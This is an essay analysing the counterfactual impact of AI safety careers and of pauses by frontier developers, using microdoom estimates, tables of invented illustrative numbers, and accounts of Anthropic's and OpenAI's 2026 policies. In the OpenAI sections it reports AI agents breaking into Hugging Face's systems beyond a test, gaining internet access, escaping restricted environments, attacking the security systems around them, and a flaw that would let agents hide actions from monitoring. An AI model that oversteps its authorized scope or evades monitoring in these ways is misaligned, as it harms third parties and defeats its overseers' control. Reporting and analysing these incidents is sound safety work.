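This count covers staff at organizations that its author could identify as working on AI safety, with numbers estimated largely from their websites. It leaves out many academics and Chinese institutes. It lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where one researcher counts about 18 doing technical work. It also overcounts in places, listing 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where a staff member thinks perhaps a quarter of them work on relevant topics.

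80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* also says 1,100 may be an undercount. It estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks, though not all of them on the risk of AI systems seeking power. Todd is "pretty confident" that the number working on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, is in the thousands and not the tens of thousands. The AI companies employ far fewer. Olson (2026) wrote in March, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that the people making sure AI is safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

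Nobody appears to have published a full count for 2026. Training fellowships for technical researchers expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates this year, more than the entire 2025 count, although some people attend several programs and others will leave the field. The South Korean press report *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들* (Segye Ilbo) cites LinkedIn data showing that demand for AI safety hires rose 91% in a year.

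The diminishing-returns formula gives 16 microdooms for the next career when the field has 1,100 people, and 5 when it has 3,500. It gives 49 for someone who joined when there were 350, but if the field was going to grow to 3,500 with or without that person, their presence makes a difference of about 5. A commenter implied this in warning that the model underestimates how many people will eventually work on the problem.

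Zhang's comfortable funding bar is about $1 million per microdoom, so 5 microdooms would justify $5 million in funding. That would cover 10 to 14 years of salary for an alignment researcher at Anthropic, which Segye Ilbo puts at $350,000 to $500,000 a year. The models' author gets $40 million for a single microdoom using Khorton's method, but that method estimates what a microdoom is worth rather than its price.

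### The assumed 20 points

The 20-percentage-point figure is not based on data, and it has implausible consequences. The curve implies that the first person to work on AI safety removed 1.2 percentage points of risk, or 12,000 microdooms, and that the first 350 people removed 10 points. Sempere guesses that the whole field has removed at most 2 points so far. If 2,000 people have removed half a point, that averages 2.5 microdooms per person, and the next person would presumably remove less.

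Forecasts of total risk also limit how much one researcher can reduce it. They already account for today's safety work, so they should be compared only with the part of the curve beyond the field's present size. The table makes the most favorable assumption, that a workforce of 100,000 would eliminate all the remaining risk in each forecast, and spreads the reduction logarithmically from the field's present size.

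| Risk still to be removed | Source of the figure | Next person in a field of 1,100 | Next person in a field of 3,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 points at 1,100 people, 5.8 at 3,500 | the model's own 20 points | 16 microdooms | 5 microdooms |
| 0.38 points | superforecasters, 2022 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 points | domain experts, 2022 | 6 | 2.6 |
| 10 points | median AI researcher, December 2024 | 20 | 8.5 |

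Under every model, one more professional averts at least one microdoom. This does not hold with the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk, even if a large enough workforce could remove all of that risk. With the median AI researcher's estimate, which also covers permanent disempowerment, the figure is higher than the model's original one, because in the model the first 3,500 people have already removed 14 of the 20 points of risk.

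According to 80,000 Hours, some people think progress is virtually impossible without stopping all AI development. They should replace the 20 points with a figure close to zero, however likely they think catastrophe is.

Commenters raised two further problems. The first is that microdooms measure total risk, so the length of the dangerous period affects the answer. Two people may agree on how much a project lowers the risk over the next few years, but if one of them expects the danger to last a hundred times longer, that person will credit it with far fewer microdooms. The second is how much to trust a calculation made of guesses. GiveWell, which evaluates health charities, adjusts such estimates toward a skeptical starting point, because its staff have usually found more unwarranted optimism the harder they looked. AI safety researchers get much less feedback than health charities on whether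 their work succeeds, which is a reason for a larger adjustment.

### Taking a job is different from adding a person

All the calculations for a newcomer assume that the field grows by one person. But a newcomer usually takes a job or fellowship that somebody else might have taken. Many of the fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If the next candidate is nearly as good, the counterfactual effect of accepting a place is the small difference between the two people. Similarly, if another team would have reached a research result a year later, the counterfactual effect is to get the result a year sooner, which may matter if AI is advancing quickly.

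Experienced people are harder to replace. Organizations have plenty of promising juniors but too few senior researchers to supervise them, and they struggle to find research managers and heads of operations. A manager who enables an organization to employ four more researchers adds five people to the field. In a field of 3,500 people, that is about 25 microdooms on the logarithmic curve, if the four would otherwise have done nothing useful for safety. An accomplished researcher may therefore do more good by managing others, though the three models don't show this.

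Like Sempere's estimate, the models leave out the harm that safety research can do. It can make AI products more useful and so speed up their development, or give decision makers false confidence. Fixing small failures may remove warnings that would have led to stronger precautions. Researchers also have career reasons to publish insights that would be safer kept private. If a career that would avert 5 microdooms has a 30% chance of adding 5 instead, its expected effect falls to 2 averted, and at a 50% chance to zero.

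### Inside a frontier developer

The objection about harm is most serious for people who work at the companies building the most capable models. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* criticizes 80,000 Hours for listing jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, some of which are in policy lobbying or engineering support. It argues that OpenAI's push to scale up its models led Google and others to copy it, that Anthropic is on a similar path, and that safety-minded people should support neither company. One reader asked in reply whether it would be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety. Safety employees reduce the risk if the companies would otherwise build the same models at the same speed with fewer precautions, but they may increase it if their presence makes it easier to recruit engineers or reassure regulators.

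There is some rough evidence on the balance between the two kinds of work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of technical safety staff grows by 21% a year. A reader suggested that capabilities work was growing by 30–40% a year, citing the growth of OpenAI, from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and of its competitors.

Safety staff at a frontier developer could still matter more than would be expected from their numbers, because few of them are close to each decision. The 2025 count lists 40 people doing technical safety work at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, though these figures are probably too low. A member of such a team might find a dangerous behavior before release, or persuade a manager to delay. A model that treats every member of the field as one more unit of labor leaves out these effects.

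Employees can also leave and say why, as Jacob Coxon did. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) credits his accusations with prompting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other AI chiefs to call for a slowdown. If so, his resignation did more than most researchers could hope to do in a career. But it followed two months of disclosures about AI agents acting without permission, including an attack on the software platform Hugging Face. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, treats the resignation as the tipping point of a change that the attack had already accelerated. He quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters had grown as much in one week as in the whole previous year, though AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

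A tipping point makes the counterfactual effect especially hard to judge. Without Coxon, the next resignation might have set off the same reaction a few weeks later. If so, Coxon only brought the reaction forward, which is valuable only if those weeks mattered. There have been later resignations. Robert O'Callahan, for example, has since left a Google team designing faster and cheaper AI chips because he thinks AI is already progressing too fast.

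Other departures have had less visible results. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, left Google DeepMind after raising concerns about its defense agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*. Colleagues in London are trying to form a union, and more than 1,100 researchers at leading labs have signed a petition for government help in slowing AI development. People who resign also give up whatever influence they had inside. But thezvi writes that companies discourage current staff from discussing existential risk publicly, mostly through cultural pressure.

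Nobody appears to have published an estimate in microdooms of what an employee of a frontier developer can do. The calculation would have two parts:

*employee's effect = change in the probability that the company takes a decision × effect of that decision on the risk*

If one employee raises the chance that a company adopts a safety rule worth 1,000 microdooms by one percentage point, that employee averts 10 microdooms. This is twice what the logarithmic curve gives for the next researcher in a field of 3,500. If the employee raised the chance by only half a percentage point, the two would be equal. The one percentage point and the 1,000 microdooms are invented for illustration, and the rule's actual value depends on what rivals do.

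## Anthropic: whether one developer's restraint changes the outcome

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its own models, because the policy's value depends on what rivals do. In version 2.2 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025), the company described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks "below acceptable levels". The commitment applied whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), which took effect on 24 February.

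Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. The total risk from all developers is what matters to society, and if one developer paused to add safety measures while others carried on without strong ones, the world might end up less safe. In that case "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

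Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that would double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one. Anthropic will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument about its own risk. Anthropic will then delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

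Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July without restoring the old pledge. Anthropic (2026) says the first of these revisions clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases the two promises do not cover. In November it was considering a further update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.

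The first situation may be closer than it was in February. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration, based on the models it expects rather than those it has. The promise to delay also requires clear evidence that no competitor is close. Such evidence is harder to obtain, and Anthropic itself decides whether it has enough.

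Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, treats the change as a matter of trust in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. Holden Karnofsky, who was not yet at the company when it made them, argued for the change and considers the specific commitments a mistake. The research organization GovAI takes a position between the two in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but it worries about how other companies will use the example.

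### The parts of a developer's effect

Whether Anthropic's reasoning is right depends on four quantities. Suppose that one AI system will determine whether a catastrophe happens, and that a developer is considering a new safety rule. Let *p* be the probability that this developer would build that system, and *d* the number of percentage points by which the rule makes its system safer than a rival's. Following the rule takes time, and *r* is the probability that a rival overtakes the developer as a result. The probability that rivals copy the rule is *c*.

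*risk removed = d × p × (1 − r) + d × c × [1 − p × (1 − r)]*

The first term is the effect through the developer's own system, and the second is the effect through a rival's.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Five developers are equally likely to build the deciding system, so *p* is 20%. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if the builder follows ordinary practice and 9% if it follows the rule, so *d* is one percentage point. If the rule makes the developer lose its place half the time, the direct effect is 20% × 50% × 1 point, or 10 basis points, which happens to equal the 1,000 microdooms assumed for the safety rule in the employee example. A 10% chance that the rivals copy the rule adds another 9 basis points.

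| A rival overtakes | Rivals copy the rule | Basis points removed through own system | Basis points removed through rivals' systems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | never | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| half the time | never | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| half the time | 10% chance | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| half the time | 50% chance | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| always | never | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| always | 50% chance | 0 | 50 | 50 |

In the case where a rival overtakes half the time, an 11% chance that other developers adopt the rule reduces risk as much as the rule's direct effect inside the company. That direct effect is also limited if the baseline risk is low. At the superforecasters' risk estimate of 0.38%, a developer with a one in five chance of building the deciding system could remove at most 7.6 basis points of risk through that system, even if it were perfectly safe.

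The same numbers can illustrate Anthropic's worry about pausing. Suppose it already works at a 9% risk while its four rivals work at 10%, which makes the overall probability 9.8%. If it stops for good and the rivals change nothing, the probability rises by 20 basis points to 10%. Stopping would lower the probability only if it eased the pressure on the rivals enough to bring their own risk below 9.8%.

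All this assumes that a single system decides the outcome. If each of five developers instead has a separate 2% chance of causing a catastrophe by accident, the total risk is about 9.6%. If one of them stops, the total falls by 1.8 percentage points to about 7.8%, a change about nine times as large as the one in the previous example and in the opposite direction. Anthropic's argument therefore fits a race in which the first developer to get there determines what follows. It also fits deliberate misuse, since an attacker can turn to whichever model has the weakest safeguards. It is much less convincing for accidents inside a company, although rivals would probably take over some of the absent company's customers and run more systems to serve them.

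Anthropic's current policy sets rules for what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its systems add relatively little to the risks that other developers' systems unavoidably pose. If Anthropic relies partly on that argument when the industry-wide risk is high, it must compare its models and precautions with its competitors' and report what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

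The weak point of the argument is the word "unavoidably". Each of five developers could assume the other four will continue and correctly conclude that its own withdrawal would change little. Together, they could still be running a risk that none of them would accept alone.

### How far ahead a developer can be

How replaceable a developer is depends mainly on how quickly a rival can do the same thing. According to data up to mid-2026 from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the median capability lead lasted about seven weeks. Open models, which anyone can download and run, lagged by about four months.

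Amodei similarly says that US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. His figures come from a quotation in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile report on his essay of 30 November, but they are consistent with other statements from the company. In a paper on competition with China, Anthropic writes that Chinese labs are "not far behind" in model intelligence, though they have much less computing power.

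The number of developers near the frontier depends on how far behind the leader a developer can be and still count. At least Anthropic, OpenAI and Google count if the limit is a few months, and Chinese companies also count if it is a year.

A developer may have a longer lead than its time at the top of public rankings suggests, because the rankings cover only released models and it may have a better one in-house. Amodei, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic could hold the model back because it had that lead, and doing so for four months used up much of it.

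A simple limit follows. If a developer pauses and the others carry on at the same speed, the pause postpones the arrival of a dangerous capability by no more than the developer's lead:

*delay for the world = the pause or the lead over the nearest developer that continues, whichever is shorter*

A developer that pauses alone can delay a capability by no more than its lead over the next developer. With a three-month lead, a six-week pause can gain six weeks, but a year-long pause gains only three months, because after that another developer has the same capability. A developer in second place gains nothing by pausing alone. If all the US developers paused together, the nearest one still working would be Chinese, and by Amodei's figures the limit would rise to between six and twelve months.

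By this reasoning, Anthropic's new policy is less arbitrary than it looks. Anthropic still promises to delay if it is well ahead, since a delay then gains time even if nobody follows. It also promises to delay if all its competitors are already careful. It no longer tries to make others stop by stopping first, a possibility the formula leaves out.

The limit assumes that rivals keep the same speed, and they might not. A commenter in the forum discussion *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* suggests that stronger competition makes companies more willing to cut corners to release first. If so, a pause by one company could lead others to take more time. Rivals may also learn less when the leader has nothing new to show, though the same commenter guesses that Anthropic leaks relatively little through its research. But if somebody steals the leader's model,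 the lead disappears at once, so better security can preserve more time than a longer pause.

Shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, partly because it did not want to start a race, Amodei recalled at a Council on Foreign Relations event. The race started without Anthropic, an early example of how little a unilateral delay may gain. Amodei said the delay had real commercial costs but also set the company's culture.

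### Six weeks in the winter of 2026

In the most recent test, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* adds that no safety incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

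Rivals did not visibly slow down. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last ranks first on an index of coding agents. It must have planned those releases well before the essay of 30 November, so they show only that frontier models kept advancing while Anthropic waited.

How Anthropic uses the delay may matter more than the delay itself. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company moved several dozen technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than a hundred others. Such work reduces the risk from Anthropic's own models even if every rival keeps developing its models.

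A six-week pause also means giving up more progress than it used to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI, according to The Straits Times. At double speed, a developer could achieve in those six weeks what once took twelve. A developer that pauses therefore loses more by giving up its lead, and a rival with the same help would catch up sooner.

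Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For the first 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research that makes later models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, when the only safe thing is to stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the critical level. The waits would then add up to 84 days. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, which would add up to 12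 to 18 months over six generations.

Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company itself decides which research counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14 days, and which counts as capabilities research. The blogger still believes a delay took place, because Anthropic had already mentioned one of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. He also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, including Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

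### Whether rivals copy

Verification matters because a rival can hardly match a pause it cannot see. Anthropic's promise to keep up with careful competitors requires strong evidence that they are careful, and it expects them to need the same evidence from Anthropic. Independent evaluators inside the companies could provide some of this evidence. In September, Anthropic committed to accepting such evaluators, and it has since begun working with METR. A White House accord with several companies has encouraged similar steps.

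Amodei relies heavily on other companies copying Anthropic's responsible practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and his main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few candidates do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that people underestimate how strong these effects are.

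His account is plausible, but he is describing his own company's influence and gives no figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting story but suggests that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite whatever practice they think it values. That would give the company they turned down a false impression of what attracts staff.

The Responsible Scaling Policy is a better test because the publication dates are public. Anthropic published the first such policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own frameworks. They might have done so anyway, under pressure from governments and their own employees. Still, if Anthropic's example made these frameworks appear sooner or made them stricter, that may have mattered more than the policy's effect on Anthropic's own models.

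Companies can also copy a competitor that loosens its safety commitments. GovAI hopes that others will adopt the public risk reports that Anthropic introduced with version 3.0, but fears that they will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In the illustrative example, if dropping the rule gave a 50% chance that the rivals dropped theirs too, that alone would add tens of basis points of risk, which would outweigh anything the company gained by staying in the race with slightly better practices.

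### Whether founding Anthropic lowered the risk

The same quantities apply to the older dispute over whether safety-minded people should have started another frontier developer at all. Keeping *p* and *d* from the example, the effect of the founding is roughly:

*change in risk = risk added by speed and competition − risk removed by better practice at rivals − p × d*

With *p* at 20% and *d* at one percentage point, the last term lowers the risk by 0.2 points. If Anthropic's founding added 0.5 points by speeding up development and its example removed 0.1, the net effect was to raise the risk by 0.2 points. If its example removed 0.4 instead, the net effect was to lower the risk by 0.1 points. People who agree about how careful Anthropic is can therefore disagree about whether it should exist.

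Amodei justifies founding Anthropic by arguing that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. He argues that a careful company at the frontier can develop safety techniques that others adopt, publish detailed analyses of the risks and argue for suitable laws. It can also fund safety research from its revenue and give researchers access to the most capable models. He rejects staying out of the field because others, including authoritarian states, would build the technology anyway. Amodei writes that such a company could reduce the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". This is a claim about the company's counterfactual effect, but he doesn't estimate the size of that effect.

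The Race to the Top works better from first place, but he also concedes its main drawback, that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A company can limit this effect by never releasing anything more advanced than its rivals' models, and it may still earn enough to support a large safety team. But a company with a lead of several months cannot release its best model without moving the frontier, and it has more acceleration to offset as its influence from leading grows.

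Mowshowitz thinks the bargain is a poor one. He argues that Anthropic induces other companies to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices. He believes even Anthropic's best practices are far from good enough, so the safety improvements can't make up for the race to superintelligence. He also cites Amodei's concession that a company in second place can still get others to improve their practices, which removes part of the reason for being in front. The two disagree partly about how hard the safety problem is. Amodei believes good choices can make the risks very small, so better practices matter a great deal, whereas Mowshowitz expects them to fall short.

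It is also hard to know whether to trust a company whose leaders argue that they must raise more money and move faster now in order to do good later. They can argue this at any point before the models become truly dangerous, and a reckless company would make the same argument. In reply, Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz finds the record mixed, crediting the company for the first Claude and Mythos but faulting it for the pledge it withdrew in February.

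Developing frontier models also gives a company influence over regulation. Amodei can propose that Congress impose a waiting period on every developer, and legislators have reason to listen because his own company would have to obey it. Such a rule would greatly reduce the problem of other developers in the United States taking the place of one that holds back. But in the Freedom Bunker report, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a video startup, warns that rules designed for companies with many lawyers let incumbents write them and shut others out.

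Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much Anthropic, or any other single developer, changes the probability of catastrophe. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with competitors in some cases, but it doesn't require an estimate of what would happen without the company. An honest estimate would need a range for each of the four quantities, and the range for copying would probably have to include negative values.

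The answer may also have been different in 2021, when Anthropic began. The commenter who discussed competition and corner-cutting believes that the company's founding, along with Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI, probably brought powerful AI significantly closer. But the commenter thinks this effect no longer matters much and doesn't consider it decisive in judging Anthropic's present strategy. Closing the company now would not undo that acceleration, and many of its researchers and much of its computing power would probably go to the rivals it had been trying to influence.

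## OpenAI's pauses and the companies' joint commitments of 2026

OpenAI halted parts of its training twice in 2026, which allows a rough check on Anthropic's claim that rivals carry on when one developer stops. The first halt followed the July attack on the software platform Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), and the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, which were outside the test.

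According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, then let them resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

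On 7 August OpenAI also announced that it would slow the development of Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the attack but might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks unaided. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

The second halt began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the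 model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

Rivals did not visibly slow down to match. Four days before OpenAI announced the August pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models did not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into the September halt, according to Tech Trenches. Google's four autumn releases followed. As with Anthropic's delay, release dates are only weak evidence of how fast rivals were working at the time.

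### What the pauses changed

The July attack shows that one developer's error can endanger others, regardless of which developer is ahead. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If OpenAI had not run the test that led to the attack, no rival would have had to attack Hugging Face instead, so more care at OpenAI would have helped even if nobody had copied it.

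The attack's implications for catastrophe are much less clear. Breaking into a software platform falls far short of permanently taking control from humanity. But Amodei warned in September that misaligned agents could do much greater harm within six to twelve months, building lasting networks of hijacked computers and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's newer model, Astra, behaves better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test with tasks so hard that a model might attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and a comparison of two models cannot isolate the effect of the pause.

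The September incident came 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest run under new security requirements. During the second halt, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents again found ways to reach the live internet. METR and Redwood Research, another organization that studies AI safety, had separately reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the repairs when they reported in October. The pauses gave OpenAI time to fix real flaws, though it is not known how many remain.

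The two halts lasted 25 days in total, about half the typical seven-week lead at the frontier. They set OpenAI back by less than 25 days, since much of its work continued. Some of the new precautions will continue to slow it down. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for monitored model use, so a fixed budget covers about a sixth less of that use.

OpenAI has not published an estimate of how the pauses affected the probability of catastrophe. If an equally advanced rival kept working, the pauses did not delay the arrival of any dangerous capability, though they may have made an accident at OpenAI less likely.

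### Who has promised what

Employees called for joint action before their chief executives did. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July petition, had 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier companies in one version and over 1,200 soon afterward. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research.

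The petition does not bind anyone, including the signatories' employers. Zvi Mowshowitz endorses it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* but points out that it asks for mechanisms to be ready for later use and does not call for a change in the current pace. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the petition helps establish common knowledge that coordination may become necessary. He wants the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

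How much common knowledge helps depends on the companies' incentives. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a game where each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all slowed down. In that game, knowing what the others think doesn't change a company's best choice, and only penalties or rewards help. But if a company prefers to slow down when its rivals do, it only needs good evidence that they are slowing down. Anthropic's promise to delay alongside careful competitors assumes this second situation.

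On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. Under his plan, each frontier developer would first give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and finally their governments would seek to coordinate with authoritarian states. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his hope that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to advance alignment, but he does not estimate the size of the reduction.

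Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that his company would do likewise. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Amodei was right, but he outlined no specific policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted endorsements of a slower pace from the four biggest developers within nine hours. Only Anthropic and OpenAI, however, made a firm pledge on evaluators, and each committed only itself.

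Embedded evaluators check whether a company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and help assess its training methods and finished models. They could also confirm to rivals that a company has paused, though they don't decide how fast it develops AI.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has more members. President Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee them. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, nor did Amazon's founder, Jeff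 Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Chinese developers are not part of the accord either.

The accord contains no commitment to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." It could still affect how safely its members work. In the earlier illustration with five developers, the risk would fall by 100 basis points if all of them adopted the safety rule, compared with 20 if one adopted it and kept its place. But Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outside evaluators 17 days before the accord. If those two would have followed the rule anyway, at most 60 basis points of the reduction would be due to the accord, and less if the others already had similar controls or break their commitments.

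OpenAI made the latest proposal on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. Altman and Brockman want a flexible limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. A company would have to show that it had reliable safeguards for the next level of capability before moving up to it. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki concedes that developers calculate it in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. The proposal does not specify what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

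### How a coalition lengthens the delay

If the runner-up joins the leader's pause, the distance between the two no longer limits the delay. The limit becomes the gap between the coalition's most advanced member and the strongest developer outside it:

*delay for the world = the pause or the coalition's lead over the strongest non-member, whichever is shorter*

Suppose company A is four months ahead of company B and twelve months ahead of company C, and there are no other companies. The table shows how many months different coalitions can gain if everyone outside them continues at the same speed.

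| Who pauses | 3-month pause | 12-month pause | 24-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| A and C | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| A and B | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 12 | 24 |

If B joins A, the longest possible delay rises from four months to twelve. If C joins instead, the maximum stays at four months because B still reaches the capability then. The coalition doesn't help with short pauses, such as one of three months, because A's lead is already long enough to cover them.

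By this arithmetic, the second step of Amodei's plan would probably not achieve the delay he hopes for. He cites a US lead over China of six to twelve months, so a coalition of every US developer could gain the first extra year only if the lead is a full twelve months. The second year would require Chinese developers to slow down too, which could happen in his third step.

The limit may be too strict, because Chinese developers depend partly on US ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December, reports that they train on the output of US models and copy methods that US companies have already shown to work. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If US companies stopped advancing, Chinese companies would have less to copy and might take longer than six or seven months to catch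 up. They could still learn from every model already released, so they would probably take less than 13 or 14 months.

Companies could also keep building models but wait longer before releasing them. A ChinaTalk article predicts that this would preserve the US lead, because followers would get access to the models later. But it would not slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies, and the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test.

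Amodei wants slower progress rather than a stop. If A and B worked at half speed and C continued at full speed, C would catch up after 24 months. By then A would be 12 months behind where it would otherwise have been, so the maximum delay is the same as for a complete halt. But if the dangerous capability is only six months away at the normal pace, working at half speed would delay it by only six months. To delay it by the full 12 months, A and B would have to work at a third of their normal speed.

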